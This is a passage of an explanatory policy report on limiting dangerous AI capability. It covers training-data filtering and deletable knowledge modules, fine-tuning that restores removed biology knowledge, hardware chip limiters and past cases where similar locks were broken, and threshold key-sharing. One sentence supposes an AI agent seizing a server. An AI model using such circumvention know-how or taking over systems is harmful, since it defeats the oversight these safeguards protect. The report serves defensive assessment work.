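| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion weights | Added error on biology questions, larger model |
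|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 170,000 | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

For the larger model, suppression multiplied the later training needed by about 20 and did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than unlearning or token filtering. Its effect on general text was very small. Timing also seems to matter, since unlearning used the same amount of medical text after training and achieved far less.

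Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 16 novels. The figures are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, which is probably much easier than learning enough facts to pass a test. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the fastest way to restore each model's lost ability. Comparing methods within one experiment is therefore more reliable than comparing results between experiments.

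### Whether filtering gets stronger in larger models

All these models are small by 2026 standards, so a developer needs to know whether the results improve or worsen with size. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models clearly widens as models grow, because a larger model learns more about the restricted subject when that material is left in its training data.

It is less clear how hard it is to close the gap again. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less later training as a share of their original training. Glarou and Jaggi's figures suggest the same trend. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, which implies that the share fell from about 0.006% for the smallest model to 0.0005% for the largest with filtering alone, but only from 0.017% to 0.010% with suppression.

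Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, and biologists use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Performance fell on viral proteins, more so in the larger models, and hardly changed on other proteins. Most of the drop came from a single family of viruses, which suggests the limit was patchy.

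Later training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models cost more to retrain, both in total and as a share of their original training, but retraining the largest still cost less than $80. It took under 0.5% of the computing used to train the model originally, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Most of the missing data is public, so getting it was not an obstacle either.

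Like many locked models, a filtered model costs far less to restore to full capability than to build from scratch. Filtering leaves out specific knowledge, but most of the cost of a model goes into general ability, which the owner gets for free. Filtering is still the best of the methods so far, because it forces an attacker to find the missing data and train the model on it. It may be enough for subjects where good data is scarce, but is unlikely to be enough where the data is easy to download.

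### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text, and a model can learn a lot from a few missed documents. Filtering also leaves the developer with no version of the model that has the removed knowledge for hospitals or vaccine researchers to use. Knowledge localisation addresses both problems.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and set out to remove its biology:

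1. They reserved a small part of each layer of the model for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved weights.
3. When it read an article that was definitely about something else, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
4. The remaining articles, which were most of the data, could change any weight.
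5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method made the model learn subjects other than biology about 5% less efficiently, but restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of later training, the same as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. Restoring that knowledge after unlearning with RMU took 13 million tokens.

The fourth step lets unlabelled biology into the shared weights, but most of it ended up in the reserved part, apparently because that part was already better at the subject and so took up more of the new material. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. With ordinary filtering, all 144 million would have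 contributed to the model's Spanish.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. They added a small module for each subject to each layer. A developer can keep or delete each subject's modules separately, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Using data filtering to train the five versions they compared would have cost five times as much.

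In a model with 800 million weights, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering and resisted later training much better than unlearning. When the researchers labelled only half the data, deletion did better than filtering. The model with deleted modules then predicted restricted text about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Deletion still left a good deal of ability, much of it probably general skill with language.

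The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion weights and found that larger models were more resistant. But they gave every attacker the same half a million tokens, which is a smaller budget relative to the size of a larger model. They acknowledge that an attacker with a bigger budget would recover part of the ability.

Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the modules that hold dangerous knowledge before releasing a model's weights. The released copy then lacks that knowledge, except for whatever leaked into the shared weights. The developer's own copy still has all of it, so it is worth stealing. A developer who instead filters dangerous material out of the training data has no such copy to protect.

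### What omission cannot prevent

A user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt, or give the model a tool that looks it up. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions. Filtered models answered well when the relevant passage came with the question. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the passage. However, no combination of defences resisted both later training and supplied passages.

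How much this matters depends on the passage. *Deep Ignorance* points out that the model adds little if anyone can find the text and understand it. The model adds more if the text is easy to find but hard to apply, since people use these models to explain and apply difficult material. The same weakness can be useful on a developer's own servers, where the developer could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library only for approved users.

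Filtering works best for specific facts that appear in a small part of the training data, and poorly for tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. In some experiments, filtering out toxic text made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because they had not learned to recognise such text.

Hacking is a hard case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and Casper and colleagues list it among the open questions. A developer who removed everything useful for breaking into computers from a model would probably also remove much of what a programmer needs to write secure code. Roland and colleagues accept that when two abilities overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them.

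General reasoning is even harder to filter out, because no particular set of documents teaches it. A model that reasons well may also work out facts that the filter removed. Bostrom raised this objection to restricting an AI's data, and nobody has properly tested it on a language model. The filtered models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion weights and would not have been good at such inferences, so they provide little evidence about what a frontier model could reconstruct from ordinary chemistry and biology.

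*Deep Ignorance* tested whether teaching a model false information about the subject would strengthen a filter, and found no convincing benefit. Training on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores, possibly because it familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary.

### Whether restricting open weights makes people safer

If every limit in the weights is removable at some price, the obvious alternative is not to release the weights of dangerous models. Gomes argues that this could make matters worse, for three reasons:

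- **Dependence.** Most countries cannot train advanced models. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Open weights give the others a way to run and adapt models without relying on foreign companies.
- **Displacement.** People who lose access to open models do not stop wanting them. Without a supervised alternative, they turn to informal channels or to providers in countries with weaker rules, where regulators see less.
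- **A misplaced target.** Further training can also strip the safeguards from closed models if the provider lets customers fine-tune them, so restricting downloads leaves part of the problem untouched.

Gomes would allow wide release and put the safeguards in the hardware, using attestation and designs such as flexHEG.

The first argument is strong, and Casper and colleagues agree with much of it. They say that open weights spread power more widely and allow independent safety research, such as the work that followed the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

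The evidence for displacement is weaker. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade controls on chips and on public AI services, but not that withholding the weights of a dangerous model leads to more harm than releasing them.

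The third argument overlooks what a provider can do after a mistake. A company that offers fine-tuning can monitor how customers use the results, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of these things. Hardware safeguards would not fill this gap soon, because the consumer machines Gomes describes lack them and people will keep using those machines for years.

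Much of the disagreement is about what to restrict. A developer who can separate the dangerous subject from the rest could release a model without it, which would give a hospital or a government in a poorer country most of what it needs. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, with partial access first, so that the developer can find unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

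For abilities that nobody can separate, such as hacking, the developer has to choose between releasing the model and keeping the weights private. Keeping them private may only help for the months that open models need to catch up. But defenders can use those months to fix flaws or prepare treatments, and publishing the weights permanently ends that opportunity. Maiwald and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for biological models, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore what the filter removed.

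## Testing whether the protections hold

Most limiters for AI chips are still only designs, so the best evidence on how long such protections last comes from locks that companies have already sold.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that gamers wanted. Mining meant repeating a hash calculation as fast as possible in return for payment. That February, NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50%. Miners could buy a separate line of cards instead.

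Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop users from removing the Ethereum mining limit on the GeForce RTX 3060, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. The company also said that nobody could restore full speed by returning to an older driver.

The card went on sale on 25 February, and Nvidia accidentally undid the limit less than three weeks later. In March the company sent a new driver to developers and Windows testers. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that the driver lacked the complete limit and let the card mine at full speed. Nvidia explained that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. But people already had copies, which the card still accepted because they carried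 Nvidia's genuine signature and had no expiry date. Blocking older drivers did not help, because this one was new. The damage was partial because some of the driver's other checks still worked and most large miners used Linux.

Miners had good reason to keep trying to remove the limit. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day, so halving its speed would have cost a miner at least $2.50 a day, or about $900 a year. At that rate, the owner of 1,000 cards could gain about $900,000 a year by removing the limit.

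From late May 2021, Nvidia applied the limit to newly made cards of three more models, according to NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards people already owned kept their full speed. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* reports that software restored several limited models to 70–80% of full speed within weeks. On 7 May 2022, just over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash said it could fully unlock some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

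Nvidia's limit on crypto-mining no longer had a purpose after Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. The next month, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) compared an old driver with a new one, in which Nvidia had removed the limit, on the same card. Removing the limit raised the card's mining speed on a similar currency from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second.

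Unlike Nvidia's limiter, a cap on a whole AI chip would not have to recognise one particular kind of work. The mistaken release is more relevant to AI chips, because any company that signs firmware could make the same error.

### A console, confidential computing and forgotten signatures

Microsoft's Xbox One console did much better. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) reports that the console's start-up protection held for over 12 years, until security researcher Markus Gaasedelen publicly defeated it in early 2026. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw in consoles it has sold. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model and is too complex for most people to use.

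Few accelerators are likely to stay in service for 12 years, so a chip lock that lasted that long would probably be sufficient. But the people who wanted to break a console were mostly hobbyists and pirates, while a state might try to break the lock on an AI chip. A state that succeeded would have no reason to announce it, so some locks may look stronger in the public record than they are.

Confidential computing has a worse record against attackers with physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that defeated protections on server processors, and the last also broke the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, according to SecurityWeek. The GPUs' attestation depends on the server's main processor, so an assessor has to examine that processor too.

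Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. This position may suit a cloud company that guards its own building, but an assessor should not rely on these features to stop the hardware's owner.

A fourth case involves old signatures that had not been revoked. Microsoft signs small start-up programs called shims, which let Linux run on PCs with secure boot. In 2026 the security company ESET found 11 old shims that could be used to bypass secure boot on PCs that trusted Microsoft's signature. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft revoked them in June. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, explains that several vendors had made their own versions of the shim and never updated them after others fixed the original.

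| Case | Source of the failure | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's driver, 2021 | Human error: staff released an internal version | Testing every release for the limit before signing it |
| Mining limit fully unlocked, 2022 | Probably design | Paying outsiders to attack it before launch |
| Confidential computing, 2025 | Design: the makers had excluded physical attacks | Adding physical protection around the server |
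| Xbox One, 2026 | Design: a flaw that Microsoft could not patch | More testing of the parts nobody can change |
| Old shims, 2026 | Key handling and human error | Listing everything signed and cancelling flawed versions |

In the driver and shim cases, the signature checks worked correctly but accepted software that nobody should have trusted. None of the failures above began with the theft of a maker's signing key. An assessor therefore needs to find out how a company decides what to sign, as well as where it keeps its keys.

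### Why AI chips are hard to trust

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips, drawing partly on interviews with 18 experts:

- **Mixed record.** Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. Other products have improved. Publicly known ways of unlocking an iPhone now work only if its software is several years out of date.
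- **Poor security practices.** Hardware companies seldom ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws, and other companies rarely offered more than $100,000.
- **Pressure for speed.** Security can slow a chip or delay its release, and customers pay for performance.
- **Untrusted suppliers.** The assessor may not trust the company that designed or made the chip, particularly if it is in a rival country.
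- **Untrusted surroundings.** The owner controls the building and the network.
- **Flaws that nobody can fix.** A maker can update some firmware but usually not the hardware. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The second obstacle looks the easiest to remove, but $100,000 is a small reward for a flaw that unlocks every chip of a given design. If removing the limit is worth $120,000 per chip, as in the earlier example of a chip slowed by 80%, a flaw that unlocks 1,000 chips is worth up to $120 million to their owner. A chip maker cannot match that amount, but it can pay researchers enough to look for flaws before the chip goes on sale.

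Baker and colleagues also criticise Nvidia for not giving security functions a dedicated part of the chip. This criticism seems too strong for the H100, where Gu and colleagues found a small security controller that starts before the main management processor. The last obstacle is more serious because it means most testing has to happen before manufacture.

### What an assessor should ask for

| Request | What counts as failure |
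|---|---|
| Design documents for the limiter and everything it depends on | The maker withholds a relevant part, or leaves the owner off its list of possible attackers |
| Independent attack testing | Only the maker's staff have tried, or outsiders removed the limit for less than its removal is worth |
| Physical examination of sampled chips | The maker chose the samples, or a chip differs from the documents without a good explanation |
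| Proof of key handling | One person can sign a release alone, a signature has no record, or nobody has rehearsed cancelling a key |
| Cost of removal for each adversary | The maker gives one figure for everyone, or a figure that no test supports |
| A plan for the day a flaw is found | The plan relies on patching unchangeable code, or on owners choosing to install an update |

**Design documents.** The documents should trace the limit from the key that authorises it to the circuit that enforces it. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip could contain a well-known open-source root of trust as a decoy, with no real control over the rest of the chip. Protections can hold after their design is disclosed, though makers may object that disclosure helps attackers. A Microsoft engineer described the Xbox One's protections in a public talk in 2019, according to Pure Xbox, and they held for more than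 six years afterwards.

**Attack testing.** Testers need the documents, enough time, and several chips they may destroy. They should be free to publish their results, at least after the maker has had time to respond. If the limit is in a model's weights, they should be allowed to retrain the model, because developers' own tests have often overstated how well such limits hold.

The more thorough a test is, the more informative it is when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a design contains a usable flaw. If a team that would find such a flaw half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 25%. If a hurried team that would find it only a tenth of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 38%. If three teams as good as the first work independently and all find nothing, it falls to about 8%. The assessor should therefore ask how long the testers worked and what they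 were not allowed to try.

**Sampled chips.** Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. The assessor then checks that the scans match the documented layout, and that this layout matches the documented circuit. Baker and colleagues note that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and that a laboratory could save time by using a separate chip for each layer. At $30,000 per chip, 100 chips would cost $3 million. Scanning only the security circuits would be cheaper.

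The examination should include the boot ROM. Attestation starts there, so malicious code in the ROM could report a false measurement of itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposed scale for AI audits whose top level combines destructive testing with surprise inspections. Its proposers considered that level not yet feasible.

**Key handling.** The assessor can submit a harmless release that lacks the limit and see whether the company's signing process rejects it. This test might have caught Nvidia's mistake in 2021. The assessor should also pick some past signatures at random and ask who approved each one, then watch the company cancel a test key and confirm that a chip rejects software signed with it.

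The maker should estimate separately what removing the limits would cost commercial owners, well-funded groups and states. Each estimate should separate the cost of developing a method from the cost of using it again. Unlocking the first chip mainly shows that removal is possible, so the assessor should pay the testers to unlock more.

Suppose the first success costs $2 million and each later attempt costs $3,000. If every attempt works, an owner with 1,000 chips pays about $5,000 per chip. If half the attempts ruin the chip, each success takes two attempts and destroys one $30,000 chip on average, which raises the cost to about $38,000. Both figures are far below the $120,000 that removal is worth in the earlier example, so this limiter would fail.

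Any such estimate needs an expiry date, because AI systems are getting better at finding flaws. A method that took experts a year to find when the chip was new might take far less time to find halfway through the chip's life.

If testing finds a flaw in replaceable firmware, the maker can issue a fix and raise the minimum firmware version the chip accepts. If the flaw is in the hardware, the remaining options are to cancel the affected chips' keys, inspect the chips more often or switch them off. Barnett describes the last resort for an international agreement, which is for states to power down or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a complete shutdown as reliable when all the chips are in monitored facilities, where an operator can cut the power from one point.

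The plan should state in advance what evidence triggers each step. Otherwise the maker and the owners, who would lose money from a shutdown, have a reason to argue that the flaw is not serious enough to act on.

### What machine-checked proofs add

Testers can try only some of a program's possible inputs. A licence check that reads a 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and a computer trying a billion a second would cover about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A second program checks each step of the proof.

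Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described formal verification as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex systems, though they expected AI to reduce the work involved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

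Firmware is a good candidate for this method because its most important parts are small. Some open-source hypervisors (programs that keep virtual machines apart on a shared computer) have only tens of thousands of lines of code, according to Baker and colleagues, while the Linux operating system has millions.

A reviewer still has to check exactly what the proof covers. One of Anthropic's examples shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A similar proof for a limiter's firmware would rule out a common type of flaw, but the firmware could still set the chip to full speed. A limiter needs a proof of something closer to "no input can raise the speed above 20% without a valid permission".

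Makers could also use such proofs to stop anyone from accidentally signing a version without the limit. The signing system would refuse any release that lacked a proof that the limit was present.

Proofs about code do not cover physical attacks, because they rely on the chip working as specified. Suppose the firmware contains the instruction "if the signature is invalid, stop". A proof can show that the program never continues after a failed check, provided the processor carries out the instruction correctly and its memory keeps the right values. Someone who tampers with the chip can make those assumptions false, and the proof, though still valid, then no longer describes what the chip does.

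Engineers can also formally verify a circuit design, which makes the code review more reliable and would catch some flaws before manufacture. The proof assumes that the factory built the chip as designed and that nobody has altered it since, so the assessor still needs sampled chips and physical attack tests.

### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

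| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists states | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and licences in the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links, imposed outside the chip | Near-term |
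| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative |

Most of the mechanisms an international treaty would need are in the two least mature groups. Ansari used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The attestation ratings are partly based on the belief that Nvidia's confidential computing could not cover several GPUs at once, but newer products can do this. Even so, the 2025 attacks showed that attestation still needs much work before it can withstand attacks by the hardware's owner.

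Ansari adopts the CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that protected chips would take about four more years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A project that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEG's physical security and verification methods could take "several years", but they don't estimate how long the chips would take to spread. A full flexHEG will probably take at least as long as the CNAS design, because its enclosure is meant to withstand attacks by states. Petrie and colleagues would start with weaker versions that rely on locks, seals and cameras, and they acknowledge that some readers will think the whole plan is too slow.

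AI may shorten the design work, as the progress in formal verification suggests, but factories still have to make the chips and owners have to replace their old ones. Ansari adds that governments can require new hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. If other manufacturers catch up before the mechanisms are ready, governments may no longer be able to require them.

### Chips without protection

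New limiters would not restrict existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists stockpiling legally bought, unprotected chips as one way around its scheme.

*How to Catch a GPU* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Those chips may be enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's.

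This problem will not go away quickly. If 5% of the old chips failed each year, 77% would still work after five years. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a training run needs by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a run that needs 100,000 of today's chips would need only about 400 after five years.

Owners can add some protection to old chips. Petrie and colleagues recommend developing seals and camera systems that would make existing accelerators tamper-evident, and Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices that monitor network traffic or power use. These measures can reveal misuse in a known data centre, but they don't stop a chip from working or help with undeclared chips.

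A government could also buy old chips and destroy them. At $30,000 each, replacing all 20.2 million would cost about $600 billion, though many are probably worth less by now. Buying only the chips in the largest clusters would cost less and make large training runs harder, but it would hardly affect inference.

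## Deciding who may lift the limit

Even a limiter that passes every test is only as trustworthy as the people who can lift it. Whoever can sign firmware that holds a chip to 20% of full speed can also sign firmware that lets it run at 100%, or at 1%. Every limiter needs someone authorised to change it unless the limit is fixed permanently in the circuits, in which case nobody can tighten it as algorithms improve or relax it for a hospital with a good reason.

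### Four possible authorisers

| Authoriser | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Understands the system and can act quickly | Earns money by selling capability, and has to obey its own government |
| The owner | Nobody else can interfere with the owner's work | Can lift the limit at will |
| One government | Can weigh public safety and punish violations | Can use the limit to put pressure on other countries |
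| Several parties who must sign together | No single party can lift the limit or misuse it | Slow, and may reach deadlock |

A developer normally controls the limits on its own servers. Anthropic, for instance, controls Fable 5's filters and loosened the biology filter when it proved too strict. Control by the maker is a weaker arrangement for a limit on chips, because a chipmaker that enforces the limit strictly may lose its best customers.

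Even if the owner can lift a limit, it can still stop a thief or an AI system running on the owner's machines. For example, a hospital could keep the key that lifts the limit in a safe, where an AI agent that had taken over the server could not reach it. Such a limit doesn't help enforce an export rule or a treaty, because the owner is then the person it has to stop.

A government or its successor can change its mind about lifting a limit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. The department could not have reversed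 its decision so easily if it had been lifting limits on chips already in China.

Sharing control between a maker and its home government may add little protection, because two key holders with a lot of influence over each other are not independent. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly.

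### Three signatures out of five

The simplest way to share control is to store five public keys in the chip and have it accept an order only with valid signatures from any three of the five keyholders. Threshold signing gives similar protection with a single ordinary signature, so it also works on a chip that has room for only one public key. It relies on a secret-splitting method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

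To split a private key among five holders so that any three can recover it, someone picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, then gives each holder a different point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the parabola and therefore the key. Two holders cannot, because many different parabolas pass through their two points.

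In the earlier toy licence, the regulator's private key was 7. Take the parabola 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², which equals 7 when *x* is 0:

| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. But then whoever did the sum could sign alone from that day on. Threshold signing produces the signature without putting the key back together:

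1. The licence has the hash 4. Each holder raises 4 to the power of their own share and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The results are 16, 4 and 25.
2. A coordinator combines the results, using the same multipliers as powers: 16³ × 25 ÷ 4³ = 1,600. The remainder after division by 33 is 16.
3. This is the signature the regulator produced when it held the whole key, so the chip accepts it.

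With full-sized numbers, the coordinator cannot work back from the results to the shares. Real schemes also use shares chosen so that two holders together learn practically nothing about the key. But whoever picks the parabola knows the key, so the holders should use a more elaborate method that lets them generate the key jointly.

The method works because RSA lets people combine partial results by multiplying them. Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA, the best candidate for checking firmware, don't allow this. A chip that uses them would do better to check three separate signatures, which at the smallest standard size would together take up about 24 kilobytes.

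### When keys are stolen, destroyed or withheld

Say that each holder has a 5% chance each year of having their share stolen, and a separate 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. If these events are independent, the number of signatures required makes a large difference:

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the holders cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single holder | 5% | 5% |
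| Any one of five | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five holders to sign is a good compromise, but only if the holders are independent. If three of them keep their shares in the same type of device, one flaw could expose all three shares. If three live in the same country, one court order could compel them to produce a signature.

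If someone steals one or two shares, the holders can pick a new parabola for the same key and destroy their old shares. The public key stays the same, so the chips don't need to change. A thief with three shares can sign anything, and the maker then has to cancel the public key and switch to a spare. In Petrie's embedded blocks, the public key is part of the circuit, so it could not be replaced if someone stole the block's signing key.

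If the holders lose too many shares, a licensed chip stops when its licence runs out. A chip that stays slow until someone lifts the limit will be slow permanently, and a chip that slows only on command can no longer be slowed. The designer should decide which of these outcomes is tolerable before choosing the chip's default behaviour.

Holders can also refuse to sign. Two of the five might represent the United States and an ally, two might represent China and a partner, and the fifth might be neutral. Under a three-of-five rule, neither side can lift a limit or block a decision alone, so the neutral holder decides every dispute and will come under pressure from both. If the rule requires four signatures, either side can block a decision. This is desirable for lifting a limit on training but dangerous for renewing licences, because either side could shut down everyone's chips by refusing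 to sign. The two decisions therefore need different thresholds, such as four signatures to lift a limit and three to renew licences.

People cannot review every licence, because a million chips with Petrie's blocks might need 230,000 signatures a second. The holders could instead authorise an automated server for a month at a time. Someone who broke into the server could then issue licences only until the authorisation expired, if the chips can check the date.

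### A target for attackers

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued that building kill switches and back doors into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It considers a permanent control that the user cannot remove to be a vulnerability. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to eliminate the risk, and NVIDIA sees no reason to create new flaws on purpose. It also rejects comparisons with the feature for wiping a lost phone, because users choose whether to turn that on.

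Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so it could read messages when it had legal authority. Researchers found fundamental flaws, and the back door itself made people distrust the system.

The Clipper Chip is a good warning about secret designs and central stores of keys, but it let the government read people's messages, which a limiter does not need to do. A limiter needs only to receive a signed command, and a designer can build it with no access to the owner's data and no way to send any out. The government split each Clipper key between two agencies, but both were American, so the split did little to reassure anyone who distrusted the American government.

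An attacker could still use the limiter to disrupt legitimate work, even with a published design and a shared key. Designers could reduce the damage by building a minimum speed into the circuits, so that even someone with every key could slow the chip to 20% of full speed but not stop it. A hospital could keep its most urgent work running at that speed. However, nobody could then use the limiter to stop a dangerous system completely.

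### Coercion and lost customers

China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia in 2025 about a back door it said was in the H20, a chip Nvidia made to sell in China under American export rules. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that there was one, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator has also asked whether location checks could give the United States access to secure systems, TRT World reports.

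The regulator's concern applies whether or not the H20 has a back door. A country that runs its hospitals, banks or army on chips a rival can slow gives that rival a means of coercion, even if the rival never uses it. American officials would presumably object just as strongly to chips Beijing could switch off.

FlexHEG's designers intend to publish the design, which helps with this objection because the buyer's own experts can check it for hidden functions. But even if the limit works exactly as published, a government that alone holds the key can use the limit for coercion. The only remedy is to give a share of the key to the buyer's country or to someone it trusts, but the buyer's country can then help block a decision to tighten the limit.

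Chip makers' commercial objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. In March 2026, Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*. He said that rushing unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that the requirements would drive away the countries the United States wants as customers. It favors giving more money and staff to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, instead.

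The claim that the technology is untested has become harder to defend, at least for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 and that demanding proof at global scale before allowing any deployment is a catch-22. Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply.

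The objection about trust still applies, and it is stronger for a limiter than for a location check. A buyer may accept a chip that reports which country it is in but refuse one that a foreign official can slow down. Buyers are more likely to switch suppliers if they can get comparable chips without the limit, so the objection will become stronger as other countries' chips improve.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

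In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which is about finding chips rather than disabling them. A House committee approved it on 26 March. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Eastland reported for Bloomberg that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed very little.

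The Act was not yet law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but lawmakers still disagreed about parts of this one. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported on 5 December that twelve senators wanted to remove the bill's provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

The June version would have these main effects:

- **Location.** Within a year, the Commerce Department must require exported data-centre AI chips to have a reliable way of showing whether someone has illegally diverted them. It may accept on-site audits, statements from trusted companies, electronic location checks or other methods.
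- **Tampering.** The department may require companies to report failed checks, including signs that someone has tried to disable or deceive the mechanism.
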